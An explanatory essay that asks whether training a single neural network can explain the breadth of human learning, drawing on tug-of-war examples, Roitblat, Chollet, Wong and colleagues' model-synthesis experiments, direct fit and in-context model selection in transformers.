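# Can optimising a single model account for the generality of human learning?

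## What the claim says, and what "one model" means

In machine learning, a program learns to do a task by fitting itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most current systems, including chatbots built on large language models, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. People also learn from examples, but one person can learn to cook, drive and keep accounts, often from little practice, and can make some progress on a problem that nobody has met before. Researchers disagree about whether the method behind neural networks can account for that breadth. Some hold that it can't, because it optimises one model, while people build many models, choose among them and combine them.

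Much of the disagreement comes from writers using the word "model" to mean different things. We can start with what happens when someone trains a network.

### How training works

Suppose we want a network that predicts who will win a tug-of-war. The input is how many people pull on each side and what each of them weighs, and the output is the probability that the left side wins. How the network computes the output from the input depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers, which we can write together as θ. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

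To improve them we need records of past matches and a loss, which is a formula for how bad the predictions are. A common choice charges the network −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the side that actually won. If the network gave the winner 0.9, the charge is about 0.11. If it gave the winner 0.1, the charge is about 2.3. Averaged over *n* recorded matches, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(winner of match i)

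Gradient descent brings this number down in small steps. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times. In the classic arrangement, the parameters then stay frozen while people use the network. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet calls the trained network a big parametric curve fitted to a large dataset.

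The recorded matches are drawn from the training distribution, which is the range of matches that could have turned up in the records and how often each sort turns up. Engineers usually hold back some of the records during training and test the network on those. A good score shows that the network did more than memorise the matches it trained on, but it shows this only for matches of the same sort.

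Suppose every match in the records has one person on each side. One network learns the rule that the side with the higher average weight wins, and another learns that the side with the higher total weight wins. With one puller on each side, the average and the total are equal, so the two networks make the same predictions on every training match and every held-back match, and their losses are identical. But if three people of 60 kg each pull against two people of 80 kg each, the trio has the higher total (180 kg against 160 kg) and the pair has the higher average (80 kg against 60 kg), so the networks predict different winners. We could not have known from the training or the testing which network we had.

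Large networks often have more parameters than training examples. According to *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025), training can then arrive at many different solutions that all fit the data perfectly. The choice among them matters little within the training distribution but may matter a great deal outside it. The three-against-two match is out-of-distribution for our networks, since the training distribution would never produce it. Chollet gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. Any guarantee about such cases requires a further assumption about how the new data relate to the old (the theorems on transfer quantify that relation). Without one, the only way to find out how a network will perform on the new data is to test it on them.

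### Getting more out of one network

Engineers rarely train a network from scratch for each task. They start with pre-training, in which the network learns from a broad mass of data, for example by predicting the next word in text from the web. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as our match records. Engineers hope that what the network learned in pre-training will make fine-tuning faster or improve its results. Using what a system learned on one task or dataset to learn another is called transfer learning. When the earlier training makes performance on the new task worse, researchers call it negative transfer.

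Multi-task training trains one network on several tasks at once. For example, the network might predict the winner of a match, the length of the match and the result of an arm-wrestling bout between the captains. Each task *k* has its own loss L_k, and gradient descent lowers their sum, Σ L_k(θ), over one shared θ. This works well when the tasks share structure. Otherwise, reducing the loss on one task may require increasing a parameter that another task needs to decrease, which is one source of negative transfer.

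In-context learning changes no parameters. When a user types last weekend's results into a chatbot and asks about next weekend, the predictions improve because those results are in the input. A network can be trained specifically to learn this way. The Cognitive Science Society's *Flexibility in Neural Network Models* explains that ordinary training on a visual concept may take thousands of images, so researchers instead train the network to learn new concepts from a few examples. Training a system on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones is called meta-learning.

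### Three meanings of "model"

So far, "model" can be read as a trained model, meaning a neural network with one set of parameters fixed by optimisation on data. Engineers use the word this way when they say that a company has released a new model.

Psychologists use "model" in a different sense. A mental model is an internal representation of a situation that one can query to predict, explain or plan. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943, and proposes that people build small mental models on the fly to suit the question. Tug-of-war is one of the sports used to test this proposal.

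The remaining sense is the problem formulation, meaning the variables, possible solutions and measure of success that someone chooses before optimisation starts. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, borrows Herbert Simon's notion of a well-structured problem, which has a starting state, a goal, a set of permitted moves and a definite test for a solution. Many real problems have none of these. Venice, for example, could raise its buildings, put barriers across the lagoon or press for lower carbon emissions, and much of the work is deciding which of these to treat as the problem. In our example, the formulation was to take the weights, output a probability and incur a loss of −log *p*, and it was chosen by us rather than by the network.

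Writers easily mix these senses. An essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models*, calls next-word predictors "low-level models" and asks for "higher-level models" of things like roofs and rain. The low-level models are trained networks and the higher-level ones are much closer to mental models, so having the first kind does not obviously mean lacking the second. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), told an interviewer that he was uncomfortable calling everything a model and wanted to keep the word for beliefs about what will happen if you take a given action.

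Tug-of-war shows how much the senses of "one model" can differ. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy are strangers, each has a fixed strength, and the stronger person always wins. If Ann beats Bob, the chance that she would also beat Cy is 2/3, because Ann is stronger than Bob in three of the six possible orders of strength, and she is also stronger than Cy in two of those three. If you then learn that Bob was paid to lose, the result is no longer evidence of Ann's strength, and the chance returns to 1/2. To reach that answer, you had to add a variable to your original mental model for whether Bob was trying. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) uses a richer version, in which players of varying strength pull alone or in teams that change from match to match.

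In principle, one neural network could do both calculations. Its parameters might represent strengths when the report of the match is plain, and both strengths and effort when the report mentions a bribe. It would then be one trained model containing two mental models. But a network might instead store only the association "won the last match, so 67%", without representing strengths at all. It would answer the plain question just as well, but it couldn't work out whether Bob and Cy together could beat Ann. That would be one trained model with no mental model. We could even train fifty networks, one for each tug-of-war club, that all store only such associations, and there would still be no mental model. So we can't infer the number of mental models from the number of networks. To find out whether actual networks contain any, we need evidence about what particular networks compute.

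### The argument in five steps

With the senses apart, we can state the claim more carefully. Roitblat, Chollet and the essay in The Gradient each defend parts of it, and assembled from those parts it runs like this:

1. Machine learning optimises within a problem formulation that someone fixed in advance.
2. People build, choose and combine formulations as situations demand.
3. The generality of human learning depends on their doing so.
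4. Transfer learning and multi-task training only reuse or enlarge the one model.
5. So transfer learning and multi-task training cannot account for that generality.

Roitblat is the main source for step 1. He lists what people contribute to a generative AI system: the training data, the architecture, the training task, the choice of problems, the measures of progress, and even the prompt. He credits the machine only with adjusting parameters through gradient descent. This is a useful corrective about who did what when he wrote, but it doesn't show that a program could never do the jobs people did.

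Steps 2 and 3 are claims about people. Chollet argues that we meet a new situation by recombining abstractions we already have into a new model for it. The essay in The Gradient adds that we have to do this because situations are combinations of a practically endless stock of parts, and no one could prepare a model for each of them beforehand.

The phrase "the one model" in step 4 is ambiguous. If it refers to the trained model, the step is true almost by definition, because fine-tuning starts from an existing set of parameters and multi-task training shares one set among many tasks. But then step 5 doesn't follow, because one set of parameters may hold many mental models, as we have just seen. If the phrase refers to a single formulation, step 5 does follow, but step 4 becomes a substantial claim that needs support. A language model trains under one outer formulation, "predict the next word",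 but the text it has to predict contains chess games, tax advice and debates about the causes of wars, each of which brings formulations of its own. The argument therefore depends on whether a fixed outer formulation keeps a network from working with new ones inside it.

The first group of opponents rejects step 4. They argue that training on broad enough data gives one network many mental models and the means to select and combine them. Chollet partly agrees. He writes that a language model has collected "millions of potentially useful mini text-processing programs", but he denies that the network can recombine them for a situation unlike those in its training data. He limits this criticism to networks used as frozen curves, and dates a change to 2024, when the leading entries in his own competition began to search for solutions, or to continue training, during the test. The disagreement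 is therefore mainly about whether a network can recombine its stored programs, rather than how many it has.

Sutton rejects step 3. In the podcast interview mentioned above, published by Patel as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton attributes the weakness of current systems to the learning rule. He argues that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but nothing in it favours a solution that generalises well to others. He pictures a person as living in one world and meeting chess and video games as different states of that world. Such a learner needs to generalise well from state to state, and more formulations would not provide this. Sutton can therefore accept something close to step 5 as a judgement on present methods while rejecting the argument that leads to it.

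Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to step 3 on different grounds. They deny that human learning has the generality the argument sets out to explain. They argue that humans adapt very well within the range of tasks that mattered to their evolution and badly elsewhere, and don't notice this because they can't see their own blind spots. Yet their practical advice is close to the claim they undercut. They call the brain a system of systems, and expect fast adaptation to need a hierarchy and diversity of models.

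### Three designs for a general learner

If the number of networks is the wrong thing to count, we need some other way of describing how a general learner might work. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from a contrast between two possibilities. Perhaps there is one process that optimises efficiently across all the problems the real world throws up. Or perhaps every such process, looked at closely, is many narrow optimisers glued together. The first reader to comment on the post pointed out that the glued-together sort covers two different designs, which leaves three in all:

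- a single optimiser, which applies one process to every task and needs no internal adaptation
- a fixed set of specialists, which handles the tasks its specialists cover and little else
- a producer of specialists, which makes a new special-purpose process when a new kind of task comes along

The claim about human learning amounts to saying that people are producers. The commenter was more cautious and thought human intelligence looks like some mixture of the producer and the fixed set.

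Existing systems don't line up with the designs in the way that a count of networks would suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues discuss networks that route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. That is close to a fixed set of specialists, and all of it sits inside one trained model. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is a stranger case. Patel, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, describes it as a general framework for training specialised players, with a separate training run for each game. Taken together with the researchers who start the runs, it does produce specialists on demand. Take the researchers away and what remains is a player of one game. (Sutton's reply was that its makers never set out to build one agent for all the games.)

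The designs also differ in how practice in one domain should affect others. According to the post, if a learner is a single optimiser, getting better at prediction in one domain should make it better in others. With a fixed set of specialists, practice in one domain doesn't help in others, and the learner can't acquire a task outside the set. With a producer, the effect depends on what the practice improved. Much of what a chess player learns concerns particular arrangements of chess pieces, and the commenter doubted that this would help even with a game as close as Go. But if practice improved the machinery that makes the specialists, the chess player might start Go as weak as any other beginner and still need fewer games to become good at it.

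## The case that people build and combine many models

Researchers have different reasons for thinking that people build their own specialised models. Some start from the number of different parts in the mind, and others from what a person can do with a game after a few minutes of play. Roitblat starts by asking who does the work when a computer solves a problem. These arguments support different parts of the claim, and some parts have better evidence than others.

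### A mind with many parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, pictured the mind as a society of dozens or hundreds of agents, each specialised for one kind of task. On this view, drinking a cup of tea takes one agent to grasp the cup, one to keep it level, one for thirst and a few more to move your arm. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (Communications of the ACM), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis contrast this picture with machine learning's preference for end-to-end networks, where a single network turns raw input into final output and is trained as a whole. They expect that any theory reducing intelligence to one principle will fail.

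Marcus and Davis use driving as their engineering example. In 2016 Nvidia built an end-to-end driving system, which turned camera pixels into steering and acceleration commands without separate modules for perception, prediction and decision-making. They report that it typically drove for only a few hours before a human had to step in, and could only stay in its lane. Waymo's more modular system drove for thousands of hours, changed lanes and found its way from one place to another. This is weak evidence that modules made the difference, because the two companies' systems must have differed in many other ways, and the comparison dates from the early years of end-to-end driving.

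Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker studied the errors children make with the English past tense. They proposed that a rule produces regular forms such as "walked", while an associative network produces irregular ones such as "sang". If they are right, people need two mechanisms even for this small part of grammar. Not everyone agrees. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already trained a single network that produced past tenses much as if it had learned the rule.

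Having many parts is also not enough to make a system general. Marcus and Davis point out that beating the world's best Go players took a combination of methods, including deep learning, reinforcement learning and search through possible continuations. Yet they also use AlphaGo, the program that won, to show how narrow AI is, because its makers would have to retrain it from scratch for a rectangular board. Despite its several mechanisms, AlphaGo could play only one game on one shape of board. Minsky's agents would also be a fixed set of specialists if nothing ever added to them, so people can be producers only if something makes new agents.

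Marcus and Davis describe a relevant experiment in which the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that had undergone cosmetic surgery to look like a skunk, with some "super smelly" stuff put inside it. The children insisted that it was still a raccoon, but they didn't reason the same way about a coffeepot that someone had turned into a bird feeder. They seem to have relied on a theory of what makes an animal the animal it is, rather than on how it looked and smelled.

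### Learning as model-building

Many cognitive scientists think that learning consists largely of building such theories. They contrast model-building with pattern recognition, which means finding features of the input that predict a label or a reward. A learner who builds models tries to work out what causes what, and can then use the resulting model to answer questions that never came up during learning, including what would have happened if things had gone differently.

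Proponents of this view illustrate the difference with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and has to get inside before time runs out. In 2015 Google DeepMind published results for DQN, a network that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, with a separate training run for each game. DQN had about 924 hours of play at each game, while the professional gamer who supplied the human scores had about two. At Frostbite, DQN still reached less than a tenth of the human level. Versions from the following year overtook the professional, but only after far more practice.

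What happens when the goal changes matters more here than the speed of learning. Someone who has just picked up Frostbite can immediately start trying to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little. This was hard for DQN because it learned a function Q(s, a), which estimates the future score from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and chose the action with the highest value. A model of the game would instead give P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* turns situation *s* into situation *s′*. Those probabilities stay the same whatever the goal is, so a player who knows them can plan for a new goal at once. The values of Q depend on the old goal, so DQN has to learn them again when the goal changes.

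The comparison could be called unfair, because the professional had spent a lifetime among solid objects and probably many hours playing video games, while DQN began with random parameters. Cognitive scientists on the model-building side accept this. They argue that people bring rich knowledge to each new task, and that we need to explain what form this knowledge takes if people can use it so quickly. They are criticising what particular networks had learned to do, not claiming that a neural network could never build models.

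Language models have since replaced Atari players as the main test of that complaint. Tenenbaum (2026), whose laboratory at MIT works on model-building, thinks the language models that predict how the human brain responds to sentences have formal linguistic competence, which is implicit knowledge of the rules of a language. But he thinks they fall far short in functional competence, which requires combining language with abilities such as causal reasoning and modelling the world. Because that judgement is about performance, newer networks could overturn it without anyone adding a separate model-builder.

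### What a new formulation buys

The designers of Frostbite had already decided what the player could do and what counted as winning. Roitblat examines who makes such decisions, using a formula from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which learning equals representation plus evaluation plus optimisation. He argues that people supply the first two terms and leave only the optimisation to the machine. He calls the machine's dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

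One of Roitblat's cases concerns Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles from 1970. Each shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to say what all the drawings in one group share and all those in the other lack. The answer could be any visual relation. In 2018 Sergii Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do a passable job on them, but only after changing the task from an open question to a multiple-choice one. His network saw five drawings from each group and then picked which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. He had pre-trained it on a million images made from 24 kinds of basic shape. Roitblat thinks most of the intelligence in the result was Kharagorgiev's.

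Another of Roitblat's examples, the mutilated chessboard, shows how much a change of formulation can help. Thirty-two dominoes, each the size of two squares, easily cover a chessboard with red and black squares. Cutting off two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62 squares, the right number for 31 dominoes. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining board?

The obvious approach is to search through the possible placements. The search starts at the first empty square, reading left to right and top to bottom. A domino that covers it must extend right or down, since no empty square lies above it or to its left. The search tries one direction, then moves to the next empty square. Whenever it gets stuck, it goes back to the last choice that still has an untried alternative. With 31 dominoes and at most two options for each, there are at most 2³¹ sequences, or about 2.1 billion. That is far too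 many for a person to check, but a computer could do it and would eventually find that no placement works. On a ten-by-ten board with the same corners missing, the computer would have to start again, with a limit of 2⁴⁹ sequences, or about 560 trillion.

The search also gives misleading signs of progress. Suppose you lay all the dominoes horizontally. Each of the six complete rows holds four, and each of the two cut rows holds three with one square left over. This places 30 dominoes and leaves two squares empty. If the loss were the number of empty squares, it would have fallen from 62 to 2, and we might think we were close to a solution.

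Now consider the colours. Opposite corners have the same colour. Suppose both missing squares were red, so that 32 black squares and 30 red ones remain. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one red square, whichever way it lies. Let D be the number of empty black squares minus the number of empty red ones:

- at the start, D = 32 − 30 = 2
- each domino takes one from both numbers, so D is still 2 after any number of dominoes
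- on a fully covered board, D = 0 − 0 = 0

So no arrangement can cover the board. After 30 dominoes, the two squares left over are always black, as they were in our attempt.

The colouring argument keeps the same board but formulates the problem differently. In the search, the variables were the positions of 31 dominoes and the possible solutions were arrangements of them. In the colouring argument, the only variable is D, and the only question is whether it can reach zero. This replaces up to billions of steps with a subtraction, and it also gives the answer for every larger board with an even number of squares on each side. Roitblat adds that colouring arguments solve many other tiling problems, whereas the result of the search applies to one board.

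The colouring argument also has limits. If we take a fresh board and remove the two black squares next to a red corner, along with any two red squares other than that corner, 30 squares of each colour remain and D is zero, but no domino can cover the corner because both its neighbours are gone. Counting colours can't show that this board is impossible to cover, so we have to look at the placements again. A good solver needs both formulations and some sense of when to switch between them, and the claim about human learning is that people have these.

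Roitblat doubts that current AI can make that change. He borrows a comparison from Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who likened solving such a problem to hunting for a diamond in a huge dark room. You can feel your way across the floor, or you can stop and look for the light switch. According to Roitblat, a present-day AI model can do either, but it can't switch from one to the other unless its designers built in both. He accepts that a system supplied with every published paper on tiling could probably select the colouring argument. But he predicts that current models will fail at insight problems whose answers nobody has published. AI systems have since obtained results on open mathematical problems that directly test this prediction.

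His list of human contributions can't establish the prediction, because it covers how people make a network, not what the finished network can do. Gradient descent only adjusts parameters, but the trained network might run a procedure that tries one formulation and switches to another if the first fails.

### A small model for each question

Roitblat says that a theory of general intelligence will have to explain how a solver finds a useful way to organise a problem, and he doesn't claim to have such a theory. Wong and colleagues propose an explanation for one kind of problem, drawing conclusions from a story about an unfamiliar situation. They call their proposal a Model Synthesis Architecture, and they built a computer version of it.

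They begin with what an ideal reasoner would do. Let τ be the story together with some questions about it, K everything the reasoner knows, and A the answers. The ideal is to compute

P(A | τ, K),

the probability of each answer given the story and all of that knowledge. The trouble is the size of K. Even if it held only 100 yes-or-no facts, they could combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Clever methods help when most of the facts have little to do with one another, but no known method is fast in every case. Most of the effort would be wasted anyway, because what you know about cathedrals won't help you predict a canoe race.

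So Wong and colleagues suggest two approximations. The reasoner first picks out a small relevant part of K, which they call K′, and then builds from it a mental model M for this one occasion:

P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M)

M has few enough variables for careful reasoning about probabilities. The hard part is choosing K′ and building M, and their system relies on a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to do both.

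Suppose the story says that Kay beat Avery in the first tug-of-war match, but pulled a shoulder muscle that limited Kay's pulling from then on. The system works through it as follows:

1. Llama translates the story and the questions into lines of code. One line states that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in match 1 and beat Avery in match 1. The code can't run yet, because nothing defines "pulled a muscle" or "beat".
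2. Llama writes down, in ordinary English, the background that the story leaves out. Athletes differ in strength, for example, and pulled muscles are rare.
3. Together with this background, Llama lists which quantities depend on which. How hard Kay pulls depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury, and the winner depends on how hard the teams pull. Llama produces eight versions of the background and the list, and a further prompt has it score them so that the system can keep the best.
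4. Llama turns the chosen version into a complete program in WebPPL, a programming language in which some steps are random draws. In one such program, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and the injury multiplies their pull by 0.7. If Kay has a strength of 100 and makes an 80% effort, Kay pulls with a force of 80 when healthy and 56 when injured. The system checks only that the program runs.
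5. An inference routine runs the program again and again, drawing new strengths, efforts and injuries each time. It throws away every run that contradicts the story and reads the answers off the rest.

We did a small version of the last step by hand for Ann, Bob and Cy when we discarded the orders of strength that contradicted Ann's win and counted the rest. The program for Kay's matches does the same with more variables. If Kay loses the second match, in some of the remaining runs the injury explains the loss, so the estimate of Kay's strength falls less than it would for a healthy athlete. Llama only wrote the program, and the inference routine computes the answers.

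### How closely the system matched people

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In all three sports, the result depends on an athlete's strength, which stays fixed, and on effort (or shooting accuracy in biathlon), which varies from match to match. The experiments differed mainly in how much the participants had to supply themselves.

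| Experiment | People judging | Stories | What the stories provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18, on all three sports | A full account of the causes, such as how strength and effort combine |
| 2 | 80 | The same 18 with new names | The names of the main causes, without the details |
| 3 | 20 | 9, on tug-of-war and canoe racing | The names of the main causes, plus a new detail from another participant |

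After each story, participants answered eight questions about who was strong, who had tried hard (or shot well) in a particular match, and who would win a new one. They answered each question by clicking five times on a scale, which let them show how unsure they were. A separate group of 20 people wrote the new details for the third experiment, after being asked for something that would change their own prediction. For example, one athlete had taken an energy drink, and another was new to the sport.

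The researchers also had Llama answer the questions by itself, either directly or after first reasoning in words (chain-of-thought). For the first two experiments, they wrote programs by hand too, one for each sport. To measure fit, they compared each system's answers with the human answers, in both their average and their spread over the scale. As a benchmark, they randomly split the human participants into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed.

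On both measures the full system was generally about as close to people as people were to one another. It fitted better overall than either version of Llama alone. The gap was small in biathlon, clearer in canoe racing than in tug-of-war, and widest in the third experiment. A conference abstract by Wong and colleagues summarising the work also reports the advantage mainly in very novel scenarios. The canoe result is interesting because canoe racing had nearly the same causal structure as tug-of-war, but psychologists had published many tug-of-war problems of this type, which could have been in Llama's training data, and none about canoes.

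Some of Llama's errors followed a pattern. In one canoe story, athlete A repeatedly beat teams that included C, then lost once to C's team. People concluded that C was rather weak and that the loss was a fluke. Llama, with or without the reasoning, rated C as especially strong and predicted that C's team would beat A's next time. The full system weighs an odd result against all the others within the same program, so one result can't easily reverse the conclusion.

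### From a good fit to a mechanism

A good fit to people's answers can't show that they build small probabilistic programs in their heads. Any process that weighs the evidence sensibly will reach much the same answers about Kay as the program did, and it needn't contain variables for strength and injury. Roitblat criticises AI benchmarks on similar grounds, arguing that knowing the cookies are missing doesn't tell you who took them. Wong and colleagues suggest looking at reaction times and at systematic shifts in people's judgments. Those would be better evidence, because two processes that reach the same answers may take different amounts of time or change their answers at different points.

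The researchers' way of measuring the fit adds to the doubt, because they pooled all participants' answers before comparing them with the system's. Suppose half the participants are certain that Kay is strong and the other half are certain that Kay is weak. The pooled answers would look like those of one careful, undecided person, although no such person took part. There is some sign of such a mismatch in the data, where people's answers bunched around definite opinions while the system's were smoother and less certain.

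Another difference is that people's answers changed noticeably between the two versions of the canoe stories, while the system's barely changed. One version didn't spell out how strength and effort combine, and people presumably filled in the missing details in their own ways. If the variety of models people can build distinguishes human thinking, the system reproduced too little of that variety.

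The comparison with Llama alone has a weakness too. When Llama wrote programs, its prompts included worked examples from the other two sports, so the prompt for a canoe program contained a tug-of-war program. When it answered alone, its prompt contained only the instructions and the story. Part of the full system's advantage may therefore come from the examples rather than the programs. Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, and the study didn't include any of the newer language models trained specifically to reason. Wong and colleagues expect such models to answer the questions better on their own, and also to write better programs inside the system. They leave open which improvement would be larger.

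The third experiment was meant to test reasoning in an open world, where anything might matter, but the researchers used only nine details, chosen from 81, and each had to be about a single athlete. That rule would have excluded a remark that it was raining. Even with this restriction, the system had trouble with remarks about time, such as one that an athlete was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4. It handled them only after the researchers added an example to the prompts showing how to represent the order of events. The system was good at rearranging the parts it had, but it often failed to invent a new part when the story required one. It reduced the debt Roitblat describes, but people still had to supply some of the representation themselves.

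In the experiments, each simulated participant builds one model per story, so the results don't show whether people combine several. The system also learns nothing from one story that would help with the next, a problem its makers leave for future work. The results are therefore evidence about how people reason about a new situation, but much weaker evidence about how they learn.

The most awkward fact for the argument about machine learning is that a single trained network builds the models. Llama's pre-training had one outer formulation, to predict the next piece of text, and nobody updated its parameters during the experiments. It still wrote down new variables, dependencies and questions for story after story. It had help from examples and a fixed series of prompts, but its output is evidence against the idea that a network trained under one formulation can't produce others. Llama alone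 was less good at reasoning consistently with everything it had been told, and the researchers used the inference routine for that. They suggest that language models may be better at retrieving relevant knowledge than at integrating it into one coherent model of the situation.

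## The case that one trained network can contain many models

Wong and colleagues had Llama write each of its models as a program. A network might also hold many models in its parameters and use the right one without writing anything down. The brain is an obvious precedent for this, since it is also a network whose connections change with experience.

### Fitting the world directly

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial neural networks belong to the same family. Both adjust an enormous number of connections over an enormous number of examples until their behaviour fits, a process the researchers call direct fit. By their estimate, a cubic millimetre of cortex holds about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million parameters.

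Statistics students learn to distrust models with many parameters. Such a model can pass exactly through every data point, noise included, and go badly wrong in between. Hasson and colleagues argue that this needn't happen if the data are dense and the training discourages wild curves. They trained a small network, with about 180,600 parameters, on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all with *x* between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points within that range as well as the sine formula did, but its predictions outside it were poor.

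So the network hadn't learned the rule. Hasson and colleagues then built a curve that followed the sine wave between −5 and 5 but wandered at random on either side, and trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole curve. The network fitted all of it, while anyone who extended the sine formula from the middle would have been wrong on both sides. They think much of the real world is like the second curve. No simple formula covers faces or conversation, but a learner with dense enough experience can get by with comparing each new case to similar old ones. They call the range covered by that experience the "interpolation zone".

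Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that learned from 200 million images of 8 million people and scored 95–99% on common tests. It could also tell apart people who weren't in its training images. They argue that if those images had shown only Western faces, the network would have done badly on East Asian ones, a weakness that people share. On this account, a person is an expert on the sort of faces they have met and has no general model of faces. Some of what looks like generality in human learning could then come from experience with a wide range of examples.

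This case depends heavily on whether human experience is dense enough. Hasson and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year. GPT-2, the language model they discuss, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, or between six and seven billion words at six characters a word. A child who heard five million words a year would need more than a thousand years to hear that many. Hasson and colleagues could answer that a child also sees, acts and gets corrected, and that evolution tuned the child's brain in advance. Those advantages make the comparison less lopsided, but nobody has shown that they make up the difference.

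Their discussion of where goals come from is relevant to Roitblat's "anthropogenic debt", because children don't invent most of their problem formulations either. Other people show them which sounds count as words and which marks count as letters, and correct their mistakes. Disqualifying learners that borrow formulations would therefore disqualify much of human learning too. Roitblat could still reply that people had to invent some of these formulations, such as writing, in the first place.

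Direct fit also gives only awkward support to the view that networks contain many models, because Hasson and colleagues think that a fitted network mostly lacks explicit models of how the world works and does well without them. They accept that people can find global rules and use them in situations unlike any they have met, and that the networks of 2020 failed badly at this. They suspect that this ability grows out of direct fit, since the brain has nothing else to build it from, but they don't explain how.

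*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 position paper by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, comes closer to the claim that one trained network can contain many models. LeCun suggested that people and animals have a single world-model engine, which predicts what will happen next, and a separate configurator, which sets the engine up for the task at hand. With one engine, what you learn about falling objects by playing catch is also available when you stack plates. LeCun thought this might also explain why people can concentrate on only one demanding task at a time. The paper describes a design but reports no experiments, and it leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into parts.

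### Choosing a model from examples

In-context learning is a small working example of one network that takes on different settings. In 2022 Garg and colleagues studied it with numbers instead of text, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A simple puzzle illustrates what their network had to do.

Suppose a machine has a meter and three dials, which you can set to positive or negative numbers. The meter shows a weighted sum of the three settings, but you don't know the weights. It shows 6 when you set the dials to (1, 2, 1) and 3 when you set them to (2, 1, −1). What will it show at (0, 1, 0)?

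Two readings can't settle three weights. Here are two of the infinitely many sets that fit:

| Weights | Reading at (1, 2, 1) | Reading at (2, 1, −1) | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Prediction at (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The better guess depends on how the factory wires its machines. If it connects all three dials and draws their weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the best prediction comes from the weights with the smallest sum of squares, (1, 2, 1), which least squares gives here. If the factory connects only one dial, (0, 3, 0) is the only possibility. The Lasso, a standard method for problems in which most weights are zero, penalises the sum of absolute weights and also gives (0, 3, 0).

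Suppose the factory makes both sorts in equal numbers and doesn't label them. You can still use the readings to work out which sort you have. If all three dials worked, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a single dial to account for both readings exactly, so the better bet is a one-dial machine, and you predict 3. If the second reading had been 5, no single dial could have produced both readings. You would then switch to least squares, which gives weights of (5/3, 2, 1/3), and predict 2. Statisticians call this model selection, which means choosing the kind of model from the same few examples you use to fit it.

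Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, gave a transformer a larger version of the puzzle. Their machines, so to speak, had 20 dials. In half of the training sequences all 20 had weights, and in the other half only two did. Every sequence used a new function *f*, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Its loss was the average over sequences of

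Σ_j ( m_θ(x₁, f(x₁), …, x_{j−1}, f(x_{j−1}), x_j) − f(x_j) )²,

where m_θ is the network's prediction. Nothing in the sequence indicated which kind of function had produced it. After about a billion training sequences, the researchers froze θ and tested the network on new functions.

They gave it 16 examples at a time, too few to determine 20 weights. On each kind of function, the network did about as well as a network trained only on that kind. Garg and colleagues had already found that such single-purpose networks match least squares on functions with 20 weights and the Lasso on functions with two. Yet a network trained on only one kind did badly on the other. So the mixed network could choose between the two methods, which neither single-purpose network could do, and it lost almost no accuracy by doing so.

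How could a network with frozen parameters choose a learning method? Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved that a transformer can have parameters that make it do the following:

1. It divides the examples in its input into a training part and a validation part.
2. It runs several learning methods on the training part, which gives it predictors f₁, …, f_K.
3. It works out how far each predictor misses on the validation part.
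4. It answers with the predictor that misses least, or with a blend of those that nearly tie.

The learning in the second step can be gradient descent, as in training. In the construction, each layer of the transformer carries out roughly one step, so L + 1 layers carry out about L steps. But these steps change temporary weights for the current puzzle, which exist only in the network's activity while it processes the input. The network is one fixed model in the engineer's sense, and it fits a new small model each time someone gives it examples.

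Bai and colleagues also describe a simpler route, in which the network checks the examples' outputs before learning anything. If every output is 0 or 1, the task is probably to sort things into two classes, so the network uses a method for that. Otherwise, it fits a line.

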